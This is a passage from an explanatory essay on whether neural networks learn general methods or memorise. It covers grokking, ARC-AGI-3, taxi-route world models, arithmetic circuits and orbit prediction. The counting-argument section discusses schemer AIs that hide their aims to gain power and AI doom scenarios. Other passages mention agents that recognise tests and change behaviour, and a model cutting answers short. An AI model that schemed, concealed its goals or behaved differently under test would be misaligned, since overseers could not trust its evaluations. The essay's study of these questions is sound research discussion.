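The theory also predicted that a network could lose a general procedure it had already learned, which nobody had reported. The team trained a network on all the pairs until it was perfect, then continued training it on a small subset of them. The remaining examples were all correct and agreed with the general procedure. Yet when the subset was smaller than the critical size, test accuracy collapsed to near zero, because memorising had become the more efficient solution again. As the theory had also predicted, the strength of the weight decay did not affect the subset size at which accuracy collapsed. Near the critical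 size, a few networks ended up with a mixture of memorising and the general procedure. Out of 200 runs, at least six finished with middling test accuracy, 83% in one example.

So an agent that has learned to work something out can lose that ability through further training on examples it already gets right. It is unclear whether this happens in large language models. Varma and colleagues point out that their account needs two clearly separate kinds of solution with nothing between them, while a language model has many mechanisms that each contribute a part. Their explanation is also incomplete for small networks, because other researchers have seen grokking, though slower, without weight decay. Nanda's network, however, grokked only when the team used weight decay or a similar penalty.

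Developers can also try to build the preference in. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes design changes that reduce a network's capacity to memorise, for instance by forcing it to treat a + b and b + a alike. The researchers expected such a network to skip the memorising stage. This approach requires knowing in advance what the general solution looks like, which is easy for addition.

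### The dispute over counting

Nobody can write down the general solution for most of what people want from AI, including good conduct. People who worry about advanced AI therefore argue about what training will favour by default.

One side starts from numbers like the 16,777,216 above. *counting arguments in ai safety* describes the general form of this argument. If something comes from a space that holds many more Xs than Ys, one should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. In the version about AI, the space is all the goals a very capable system might have, and only a tiny part of it is compatible with human survival.

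In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that an AI could do well in training in many different ways, so good results are no reason to think it aims at what its makers wanted. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of the book, summarises it as claiming that AIs made by anything like current methods will have preferences very unlike human ones and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect.

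Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that deep learning can't work. Far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than fit both, so counting them would lead one to expect networks to fail on new data. Belrose and Pope were disputing a related claim by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, that schemers (AIs that hide their real aims to gain power) could have a far wider range of goals than honest AIs, but their objection applies to counting arguments in general.

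In the ten-digit example, 2^224 functions fit the 800 training numbers, but only one in 2^200 of them (less than one in 10^60) also gets the 200 held-out numbers right. If training picked evenly among the functions that fit, networks would almost never pass such a test, but they often do. So training does not pick evenly, and the number of functions that fit is almost no help in predicting which one it will produce.

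On this view, a preference for simple functions replaces the even pick. One explanation is that more weight settings produce a simple function than a complex one. Imagine a network with ten weights that can each take four values. If a function needs only two of the weights to be exactly right and the other eight have no effect, then 4^8 = 65,536 settings produce it. Only one setting produces a function that needs all ten to be exactly right. A search through the settings is therefore far more likely to find the simple function, even though a list of functions would include each one only once.

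Zack Davis shares Yudkowsky and Soares's alarm about advanced AI but makes a similar objection to their case. He thinks they mislead readers by presenting all the systems that pass a test as equally likely, regardless of how complicated they are. In his view, the real difficulty is that people don't know which training data would lead to the behaviour they want. With today's language models, people can get a fair idea of what training will produce by looking at the data, which is mostly human writing. He expects that to stop working once AIs train other AIs on machine-made data faster than people can check it.

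Pope had gone further in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, where he argued that fixing the data and the training method leaves few possibilities for the resulting mind. He cites an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million weights by adjusting only 40 numbers. The BERT copies are a problem for this argument because they shared their data, their method and nearly all their starting weights, yet some got more than half of the subject-object swaps right while others got none.

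Defenders of counting have two answers. The first is that networks do well on new data partly because engineers spent years finding methods that prevent memorising. Nobody has yet done the same for an AI's aims, so success at preventing memorising is poor evidence about those aims. The experiments on modular addition give this some support, since whether the network found the general procedure depended on a penalty the developers chose and on how many examples they supplied. The second answer is that a preference for simple functions is reassuring only if the simple function is also the safe one.

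People who argue from counting need to weight solutions by how likely training is to produce them. The weighting would have to correctly predict that networks pass ordinary held-out tests, and most of the weight would still have to fall on unintended aims. The size of the space of solutions doesn't establish this. But Belrose and Pope's title claims too much, because their argument defeats only the assumption that training is equally likely to pick any solution, and a weighted count could still be evidence.

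People who argue from simplicity have to define "simple" precisely enough to predict what training will find. A commenter on *deep learning is function approximation* lists candidates, such as the size of the mechanism or how well it tolerates noise, and says that nobody has made one work. Without such a definition, anyone can call whatever the network learned simple after the fact.

They also have to show that the simple solution is the intended one. It was in modular addition. In the BERT experiment, though, checking whether two sentences share their words is surely simpler than working out who did what to whom, and it worked for most of the training examples. For the delivery agent, "go to the address on the parcel" and "go to the paying customer's home" are about equally simple, and both fit all 1,000 trips.

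## Testing with unfamiliar problems

On 5 September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky briefly agreed on a test. Ngo had suggested that an AI might have only a shallow understanding of how to bring things about. Yudkowsky asked whether he meant that it had memorised many shallow patterns from a large dataset, and whether people could confirm this by giving it an example slightly outside that dataset and watching it fail. Ngo said that was roughly what he meant.

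Yudkowsky then began to suggest, as an example, that GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, might learn to calculate 27 × 18 without being able to find the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18 metres. But he admitted that Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, had already shown that these two tasks are very close. He had similarly said earlier in the conversation that a system trained to drive red cars well could also drive blue ones. A blue car lies outside a training set of red cars, but a system that merely recalls what to do in each traffic situation would drive it just as well. The tester therefore has to find a change that trips up an agent that recalls its answers but barely affects one that works them out.

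### What a pass is worth

Suppose a tester picks one agent at random from 100 general agents, which work out their answers, and 100 recalling agents, which retrieve theirs from memory. General agents pass the test 95% of the time, because even a sound method occasionally fails, and recalling agents pass 90% of the time, because most of the questions resemble old ones. Then 95 general agents and 90 recalling agents would pass. If the tester's agent passes, the probability that it is general rises only from 50% to 95 ÷ 185, or 51%.

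If recalling agents pass only 30% of the time, then 95 general agents and 30 recalling agents pass, and the probability that a passing agent is general rises to 95 ÷ 125, or 76%. This increase comes entirely from the recalling agents' lower pass rate, since the general agents did no better than before.

A failure on this second test is even more informative, since only 5 general agents fail it, compared with 70 recalling agents. The probability that a failing agent is general is 5 ÷ 75, or 7%. But this depends on general agents rarely failing. If half of them fail because the questions are too long or awkwardly presented, a failure lowers the probability only from 50% to 42%.

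Leaked questions similarly weaken a pass as evidence of generality. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the test questions were in the training data, and that agents relying on recall pass 90% of the time if they were and 30% if they were not. The overall pass rate for these agents is then 60%, and a pass raises the probability of generality to 61% instead of 76%.

More tests help only if a recalling agent could pass one and still fail the next. Five independent passes on the better test would raise the probability above 99%. But an agent that has stored one trick for this kind of question will pass all five, so the last four passes add no evidence beyond the first.

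Nobody knows these pass rates for real models, and the calculation leaves out agents that recognise a test and change their behaviour. It is still useful for comparing test designs, because each is meant to lower the recalling agents' pass rate without lowering the general agents' rate.

### Changed details and changed rules

The mildest change keeps the structure of a problem and alters only its details. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) did this with an elementary-school puzzle in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*. Alice has some brothers and some sisters, and the model must work out how many sisters her brother has. The answer is one more than the number of Alice's sisters, because Alice is his sister too. The team wrote four versions that differed only in the numbers, none of them above seven, and gave each version to each model at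 least 30 times.

A June 2023 version of GPT-4 got one of the four right almost every time and another wrong almost every time. All four are equally hard, so difficulty can't explain the gap. The team also ruled out trouble with the language or arithmetic by keeping the opening sentence but asking how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total. The models answered these questions reliably whatever the numbers were. The question about girls is a particularly good control because it has the same numerical answer as the original puzzle.

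Reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better on average, but their results still varied widely between versions. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results of models from late 2026 may not vary as much.

Passing every version consistently would not have shown whether a model was reasoning or pattern-matching either. Nezhurina and colleagues further trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model that had scored zero, on puzzles of this type, and it then did well across the versions. It may have learned something about families, or just to add one to the number of sisters. A tester could check by asking how many sisters one of Alice's sisters has. The right answer is then the number of sisters given in the question, so adding one gives the wrong answer. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that some companies accidentally trained their models on such puzzles.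 They compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on puzzles that existed before its release with its results on puzzles they wrote afterwards, and took the difference as evidence that the older puzzles had leaked into its training data.

A tester can also keep the wording familiar and change a rule, as in arithmetic in base 9, where the columns count ones, nines and eighty-ones instead of ones, tens and hundreds. To add 27 and 35, first add 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one nine and three ones, so write 3 and carry 1. Then 2 + 3 + 1 is 6, and the answer is 63. Someone who understands carrying only has to change the number at which they carry, but an agent that recalls ordinary sums will say 62. That error suggests recall, because a careless slip could produce any number. The tester should also check that the agent has understood the instruction, for instance by asking which number comes after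 8 (the answer is 10).

In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered rules in problems from MATH, a widely used set of mathematics questions. They tested two small Qwen models, with 3 and 7 billion weights, that they had trained further by reinforcement learning. The larger model scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on altered ones, and the smaller one fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. In one altered problem, addition and subtraction came before multiplication and division, so 2 + 3 × 4 would be 20 instead of 14. The model given this problem still calculated in the usual order.

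Chen and colleagues overstate the case when they call this definitive evidence that the model recites what it knows and does not reason. They counted an answer as correct only if it used the altered rule, so a model that could only recite would have scored close to zero, but the larger model solved two problems in five. Three doctoral students who checked 50 of the altered problems judged about 5% of them unsolvable, which is far too few to explain a fall of 34 points. But an unfamiliar rule may make a problem harder even for an agent that reasons, just as base 9 makes arithmetic harder for most people.

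### When new questions are not new enough

The same researchers also found a problem with relying on ordinary held-out questions. With reinforcement learning, the larger Qwen model did no better on MATH after training on the test questions themselves (74.00%) than after training on the separate training questions (74.04%). With supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate worked answers, training on the test questions gave a much higher score, as one would expect (64.2% compared with 42.0%).

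Chen and colleagues repeated this on four benchmarks with both models, expressing each gap as a share of the model's score after training on the test questions. The gaps ran from −0.77% to 1.07% for reinforcement learning and from 4.66% to 36.04% for supervised training. Seeing the test questions in advance gave the reinforcement-trained models almost no advantage, so a good score on unseen questions is weak evidence that they can handle anything different.

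Reinforcement learning itself may explain part of this, because it rewards the model's correct attempts but never shows it an answer. The model has little opportunity to memorise even the questions it trains on. So the tiny gap doesn't prove that the test questions were near copies of the training questions, though Chen and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks contain a lot of repetition.

Their other experiments suggest that distance from the training problems matters more than whether a question is new. They trained models on 2,000 closely related problems and tested them on five groups of 80 problems, sorted by how much their meaning differed from the training problems. Training raised the larger model's accuracy by 7.25 percentage points on the nearest group and lowered it by 2.5 points on the farthest. That drop is only two problems in 80, so it is weak evidence that training hurt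 accuracy there, but the benefit clearly shrank with distance.

They also trained five models, each on problems of a single difficulty level. The models' average scores across all levels were nearly identical, between 78.6% and 80.1%, but these averages concealed differences within each level. The models that hadn't trained on a level scored lower on it than the one that had, by an average of 2.6% on the easiest problems and 9.1% on the hardest. Models trained on hard problems did well on easy ones, but models trained on easy problems did not do well on hard ones.

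### Longer puzzles

If a tester makes a problem longer without changing its rules, the performance of an agent that relies on stored cases should drop much more than that of an agent with a general procedure such as long multiplication. Ngo imagined a similar failure in 2021, in which an AI scientist does good work for a few hours or days but forgets what it is doing when it runs for a month.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tried this with four puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 moves and ten need 1,023. The others involved jumping checkers, ferrying people across a river and rearranging stacks of blocks.

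The team chose puzzles because they distrusted the usual mathematics tests. People had done better on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, than on the 2024 one, which suggests that the 2025 problems were easier. But the models did worse on the 2025 problems, possibly because the 2024 problems were in their training data.

Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought, with closely matched models that don't. The non-reasoning models did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on harder ones. Beyond a certain puzzle size, both kinds scored zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models also began to write less, although most of their allowance of 64,000 tokens (short pieces of text) remained. The team concluded that the reasoning models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for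 planning. They also reported that the models did not benefit from explicit algorithms, which suggests that finding the method was not the only difficulty.

In one reply published the same month, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) pointed out that some of the river puzzles have no solution. Six or more pairs of people cannot all cross within the rules in a boat that holds three, but the models scored zero for failing to get them across.

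Lawsen's other objection is that some answers were longer than the models could write. At about 10 tokens a move, the full list of moves for 13 disks takes roughly 82,000 tokens. This can't be the whole explanation, as Lawsen acknowledges, because most models failed before nine disks, and the list for eight takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen suggests that the models cut their answers short. When someone else repeated the experiment, one model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

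Small slips might also be enough to cause failure on a long task. Lawsen calculates that a model that gets each token right 99.99% of the time has less than a 37% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without an error. A clerk who understands long multiplication perfectly would also make a mistake somewhere in a thousand sums if no corrections were allowed.

Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Their accuracy was very high, although there were too few trials for firm statistics. Lawsen takes this as a sign that the models' reasoning was intact, but the program is a standard example in programming courses, so a model could easily have recalled it. The Apple team's test had the opposite weakness, because a general agent might fail it. Asking for a program that solves the puzzle under a new rule that no textbook uses would have been more informative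 than either test.

In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI calls Apple's findings wrong. He blames a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. He is in a good position to know, but he also has an interest in the answer. He added that it would be interesting to revisit the results, which suggests that he had no published replication to cite. His claim is still plausible, because a general-purpose OpenAI model has since solved an open problem in mathematics.

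Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies AI planning at Arizona State University, agrees that newer models seem to solve longer problems, though unevenly. He thinks they have mostly learned from more examples of what worked steps look like, and probably haven't learned the underlying algorithm. Bubeck's claim, if true, does not refute this, because the number of disks a model can handle, whether seven or 20, is not evidence of which method it uses.

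The shape of the decline in accuracy might be more informative. If a model follows a sound procedure but makes occasional slips, its accuracy should fall gradually as the number of moves grows. If it relies on examples, its accuracy should drop sharply at about the length where the examples run out. A model that stops early would also produce a sharp drop, so the tester would have to read the failed answers as well as count them.

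### Puzzles and games with unknown rules

Each of Chollet's visual puzzles has its own rule. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out how the first grid in each pair turns into the second, and applies the same change to a new grid. Using a different rule for each puzzle makes the test much harder to pass by recall, but a solver may still get the right answer without finding the intended rule.

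Suppose that in every example the tallest shape stays and the others disappear, and the tallest shape also contains the most squares. A solver that keeps the shape with the most squares will be right until a puzzle includes a shorter, wider shape with more squares than the tallest one. According to Quanta Magazine, Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute found that reasoning models did very well on a set of analogy-like visual puzzles by using "surface-level 'shortcuts'". Mitchell says this matters in practice because people want an AI to get the right answer for the right reason so that they can trust it, including in fields where they can't easily check the result.

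A shortcut like this is a heuristic that the models found on the spot, so they were not simply recalling stored answers. Their rule fitted the examples but was not the intended one. The yes/no functions posed the same problem. A tester can expose a shortcut only by thinking of it first and writing a puzzle in which it gives a different answer from the intended rule.

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, also withholds the goal. It places the agent in small turn-based games without instructions. The agent has to try actions to discover what they do, infer what counts as winning, and then win. Its score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people can solve every environment. In the paper's April revision, the best AI score was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

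The scores then rose quickly. The foundation's July results page, *Claude Opus 5* (2026), gives that model 30.16%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reports two scores from 3 September for Astra, 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another.

A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and passes the model's moves back. It can also control how much of the earlier play the model sees, which matters in a long game. The standard harness works the same way for every company's models. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed to manage the record of earlier play. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (The Next Web, 2026) warns against reading the two scores as progress over time, since they come from the same model on the same day.

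The 37-point difference shows that a failed test can badly understate what a model can do. With different software, Astra succeeded at games it had failed or played inefficiently with the standard harness, so many of its earlier problems probably had more to do with keeping track of a long game than with working out the rules. The 99.9% is also an imperfect measure, because Astra had help from its own developer. The foundation uses 62.7% to compare models and says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. The higher score is more useful for judging what an agent might be capable of, including harm, because the people who deploy agents will also use the best software they can get.

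Neither figure shows how Astra came to play so well. In March 2026, this kind of game was new to most developers as well as to their models, which is close to the stricter novelty Chollet asks for. By September, developers had had almost six months to build practice games of the same type. Each game in the test might still have been new to Astra, and learning from practice how to explore unfamiliar games is valuable. But practice makes it easier to pass without general ability, so the same score would have been stronger evidence of generality in March.

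### Taxi routes with detours

The experiment closest to the table agent and the map agent used routes through Manhattan. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on trips across a street network with 4,580 intersections. Each example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions, one for each move to the next intersection. The models learned to predict the next direction and never saw a map. One model trained on the shortest routes between places, and another trained on random walks, which wander before reaching their destination.

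No pair of starting point and destination in the test had occurred in training. Even so, both models produced a valid route 99% of the time, and 97% of the routes from the model trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible.

The team then added detours. At each move, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal one and let the model continue from there. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

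| Chance of a detour at each move | Model trained on shortest routes | Model trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The result in the second row is worse than it looks, because a single detour was apparently enough to make most trips fail. The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 38 moves, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each move, roughly 32% of trips would include at least one, and the model failed on 31%.

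The table alone does not show that the model trained on random walks had a map. Its training routes were full of pointless turns, so a random detour was not unusual for it. The same detour put the model trained on shortest routes on a kind of route it had never seen. A test can be mildly unfamiliar to one agent and completely unfamiliar to another, even when both had the same score beforehand.

Vafa and colleagues thought that neither model had a proper map, even though nearly all of the models' moves were legal. To show why legal moves are weak evidence, they describe a version of Connect Four in which each of the seven columns holds 1,000 disks. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time because columns are hardly ever full. For a stricter test, they tried to reconstruct the street map implied by routes from the model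 trained on random walks. The result had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. A map reconstructed from correct routes, with random errors added at the same rate, was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model's map was incoherent and that its errors were not just occasional slips.

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the inside of the model trained on random walks and found that it did contain a map. They could tell which intersection the taxi had reached from the numbers passing through the network, with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the intersections. When they changed those numbers to represent a different intersection, the model usually chose the right move for the new position, so it was using this information to steer.

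The model's problem was that it sometimes lost track of the taxi's position. It represents thousands of intersections by overlapping patterns. When a trip has already been long and the destination is still far away, the pattern for the true position weakens, and the pattern for another intersection can become stronger. The model may then make a move that is legal at that other intersection but impossible where the taxi is. Such moments made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test that produced the strange map. Beckmann and colleagues also ran a severe version of the detour test, which forced the least likely legal move three times out of four. When they artificially strengthened the pattern for the true position, the model's success rate rose from 63.1% to 71.9%.

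The improvement is modest, so the model may have weaknesses other than losing its place. But the original diagnosis was wrong about this model, even though the team had checked for ordinary slips. The random errors in that check were spread evenly across the routes, while the model's errors were concentrated in long, difficult trips.

Better test design can prevent some of these misreadings. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) uses the same Manhattan task but leaves out pairs of places that require longer planning than the training did, so a wrong turn is more likely to reflect a faulty map. It also reports that networks with more layers did substantially better, which suggests some of the earlier failures came from the size and shape of the network.

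The model trained on shortest routes seems to have failed the detour test for the simple reason that it had a poor map. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections from its internal activity, and it never succeeded in the severe detour test. Both models made illegal turns when given detours, so the researchers had to examine the networks themselves to tell which one had a good map.

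## Looking for the method inside the model

The results of a finite set of tests are usually consistent with several methods, but a network carries out only one calculation for each question. Anyone who has the network's weights can record every number in that calculation, and a researcher who understands it can predict how the model will answer questions it hasn't been asked.

The numbers come without labels, so researchers have to guess what each one stands for. As in the taxi study, they check a guess by changing the numbers and seeing whether the answer changes as predicted. They use the word "circuit" for the parts of a network that together do a particular job.

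### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that their company, Anthropic, released in October 2024. A single neuron, or unit, of such a network is hard to interpret because it often responds to many unrelated things. The team therefore trained a substitute for part of the network, made of 30 million "features" that often respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 9. They traced which features activated which others, then tested this account by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

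To add 36 and 59, the model follows two paths at once. One estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 leads to one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which leads to one for a sum near 92. The other deals only with last digits. A feature for a number ending in 9 leads to one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which leads to one for a sum ending in 5. Together, the two paths give the correct answer, 95, which is the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

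Neither path carries a 1 the way long addition does. The tens digit comes from the estimate, which can be off by up to 4 without changing the answer, because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart.

A simplified version of this method shows how much storage it can save. A table of all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 needs 10,000 entries. Suppose a clerk instead sorts the numbers into 20 blocks of five and stores one rough sum for each pair of blocks, found by adding their middle numbers. That takes 400 entries, and no rough sum is wrong by more than 4. Another 100 entries give the last digit of the sum for each pair of last digits, which is enough to pick out the exact answer near the rough one, so 500 entries replace 10,000. But for numbers up to 999, the clerk would need 40,000 rough sums, while long addition would need no new entries.

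The model also uses these features outside arithmetic questions. The feature for 6 and 9 is active when the model is about to give the year of volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, in a list of references. The year is 1959 + 36, or 1995, and a stored answer to the question "36 + 59" would not have helped the model predict it. When the team replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

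A model can also use both recall and reasoning to reach a single answer. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found a chain from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. But they also found a shortcut operating alongside this chain.

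The tracing method gave the team satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. They say that even in those cases they captured a small fraction of what the model does.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four open language models, including two versions of Meta's Llama 3. The models had to answer short problems such as 226 − 68 without writing any steps. To find which parts of a model mattered, the researchers replaced one part's activity with its activity on a different problem and measured how much the answer shifted. In the smaller Llama model, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough to produce most of its correct answers.

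The team matched 91% of these neurons to simple rules. One neuron responds when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. Each rule raises the right answer's score only a little and raises the scores of many wrong answers too, but the right answer usually gets the highest total. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers.

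Switching off every neuron for one type of rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule applied to by an average of 29%, from an initial 95%. Other rules partly made up for the loss. Switching off neurons from several rules that applied to the same problem lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons from rules that did not apply to it.

The smaller Llama model still made mistakes. On the problems it got wrong, its heuristic neurons together promoted the right answer slightly less strongly than on those it got right. Some neurons also did not respond in every case that their rule covered. Too few rules did not cause the mistakes, since more heuristic neurons applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right.

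Many heuristics together can amount to an exact procedure. Suppose one rule gives the remainder when a sum is divided by 7, another the remainder for 11, and a third the remainder for 13. For 226 + 68, the remainders are 0, 8 and 8. Each remainder fits dozens of numbers from 0 to 1,000, but only 294 fits all three. The same holds for every other sum in that range, because 7 × 11 × 13 is 1,001. The network that learned modular addition combined its five circles in a similar way.

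The rules in Llama 3 have no such guarantee, and its mistakes show that they don't cover every case. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to use similar features, some for ranges and others for last digits, but its two paths make up for each other's weaknesses. Its method for two-digit sums is closer to a procedure than Llama 3's, though much of it consists of stored pieces.

Researchers may also describe the same circuit differently depending on how closely they look. Nikankin and colleagues studied four models, including GPT-J, an older open model. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that GPT-J represents each number as a point on a helix, a curve that goes round as it climbs, and combines the helices for two numbers to get the helix for their sum. Viewed on its own, a neuron that responds to even sums looks like a heuristic, but it could also be reading one part of the helix.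 Nikankin and colleagues think that repeating patterns of this kind are only part of a more complicated mechanism. Researchers could choose between the descriptions by testing which better predicts the sums that GPT-J gets wrong.

These results concern numbers that a model reads as single units and adds in one step. Nikankin and colleagues note that models reading one digit at a time might work differently. A model that writes out its steps can also do column addition in its written output, whatever its neurons do within each step.

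Reuse is another sign that a circuit is more than a set of stored answers. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, copied a small network for adding six-digit numbers into a larger one, which they trained mostly on subtraction. The larger network used the copied circuits for both tasks. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) found that heuristic neurons in three small Llama 3 models mostly follow the same rules whether a problem appears in symbols, words or code, though the match is weaker for division. These models date from 2024, so their circuits may not resemble those of the strongest models of 2026. If the finding in the title of *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) holds up, testers could use a model's circuits to predict whether it will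 handle a new format before testing it on that format.

### From orbits to forces

The experiment that comes closest to asking whether a model has found first principles is about planets. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move around the sun in ellipses, which let him predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation:

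F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law can also be used to calculate things unrelated to orbits, such as how fast a stone falls.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law. They simulated ten million sequences of the positions of up to ten planets around a star, recorded at intervals of a week or six months, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next positions. On solar systems it had not seen, its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planets don't move.

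The model could have made those predictions using either ellipses or forces. To find out which, the team gave it a new task with only a few examples. If it already tracked masses, distances and how they determine motion, those examples should be enough for it to learn forces; otherwise, it would generalize from them differently. The way it generalized, its inductive bias, would therefore reveal something about what it had learned on the old task.

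The team first trained the model further on our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the recorded points. Its predictions for the other points were poor. They then trained it on forces in 9,000 simulated single-planet systems and tested it on 1,000 more. A program searched for the formula that best reproduced the model's predictions from the masses and the distance. On five samples of the test data, it found five different formulas, none of them resembling Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance.

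As a control, Vafa and colleagues gave a much simpler program the true masses, positions and velocities. It predicted each force from the two most similar cases it had stored, and this time the formula search found Newton's law in all five samples. The program succeeded by recall, without doing any physics, because its inputs already described each situation in the right variables.

This comparison favours the control, since the transformer had to work out those quantities from the orbits. A planet's own mass is almost impossible to work out this way because it hardly affects the planet's path. To allow for this, the team included two true forces from every test system in the training data, which left only the effect of distance to be found within each system. They also tried a simpler setup with two bodies of similar mass, and the formula was still wrong.

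Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest what such models learn instead. Networks trained on records of games nearly always proposed legal moves. When the team trained a network further to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same next moves as the real one. The network had learned about as much of the board as it needed to predict the next move, which was what its original training rewarded.

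The Othello results also raise a doubt about the test. The team trained transformers to say whether black or white had more pieces on the board. One first trained to predict moves reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from scratch, so what it had learned from predicting moves helped a lot with the new task. Yet it scored no better than the untrained network on one of the team's two measures of how closely a network's guesses follow the state of the board, and worse on the other.

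Vafa and colleagues also tested OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training data presumably covered Newton's law many times. For each of five solar systems, they gave the model 450 positions of a planet and the true force at ten of them, then asked for the values at the other positions without saying that the numbers were forces. A person who thought of Newton's law could multiply a known force by the square of the planet's distance from the sun, which gives the same result everywhere in one system, and then divide that result by the square of the distance at each other position. Most of the models' predictions were poor. The test was small and used models from mid-2025, which might have done better if told what the numbers were, but it suggests that these models could have learned the law without recognising when it applied.

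*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the original failure to how the transformer received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol. The network therefore started training with no information about which bins were close together in space, and Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this only roughly. Without accurate positions, a network can't calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

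Liu and colleagues gave their own transformer ordinary coordinates instead, and added random noise during training so that it learned to tolerate small errors. When given 100 past positions, it learned Kepler's method. They could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal activity with a fit of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect, while the fit for the force was about 0.9. When they gave it only the last two positions, the results reversed, with a fit of about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. Two positions are enough to give a planet's place and velocity, which Newton's law needs, but too few to determine an ellipse.

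The model with the longer memory predicted distant positions more accurately, because its method was less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose by score would therefore have discarded the model that represented forces.

The difference could matter in unusual situations, such as when a spacecraft fires its engine partway round an orbit. For the next 100 steps, the longer model memory would contain positions from two different ellipses. The model with the shorter memory would need only two new positions to recover. Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based model would generalise better to unfamiliar situations. Their measurements show that the network contains information about the force, but not that the network uses this information to make predictions. The method also finds only quantities that a researcher thinks to look for, which is a greater limitation in audits for hidden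 aims.

Vafa and colleagues' result shows that a transformer can predict orbits almost perfectly without learning the physical law behind them. It doesn't show that transformers can't learn physical laws this way. Liu and colleagues' work shows that whether a model learns the law can depend heavily on a design choice such as the length of its memory.

### The documents behind an answer

A model's training data offers another kind of evidence. If the model recalls stored answers, the documents containing them should influence its output most, but if it applies a method, documents that demonstrate the method should matter more.

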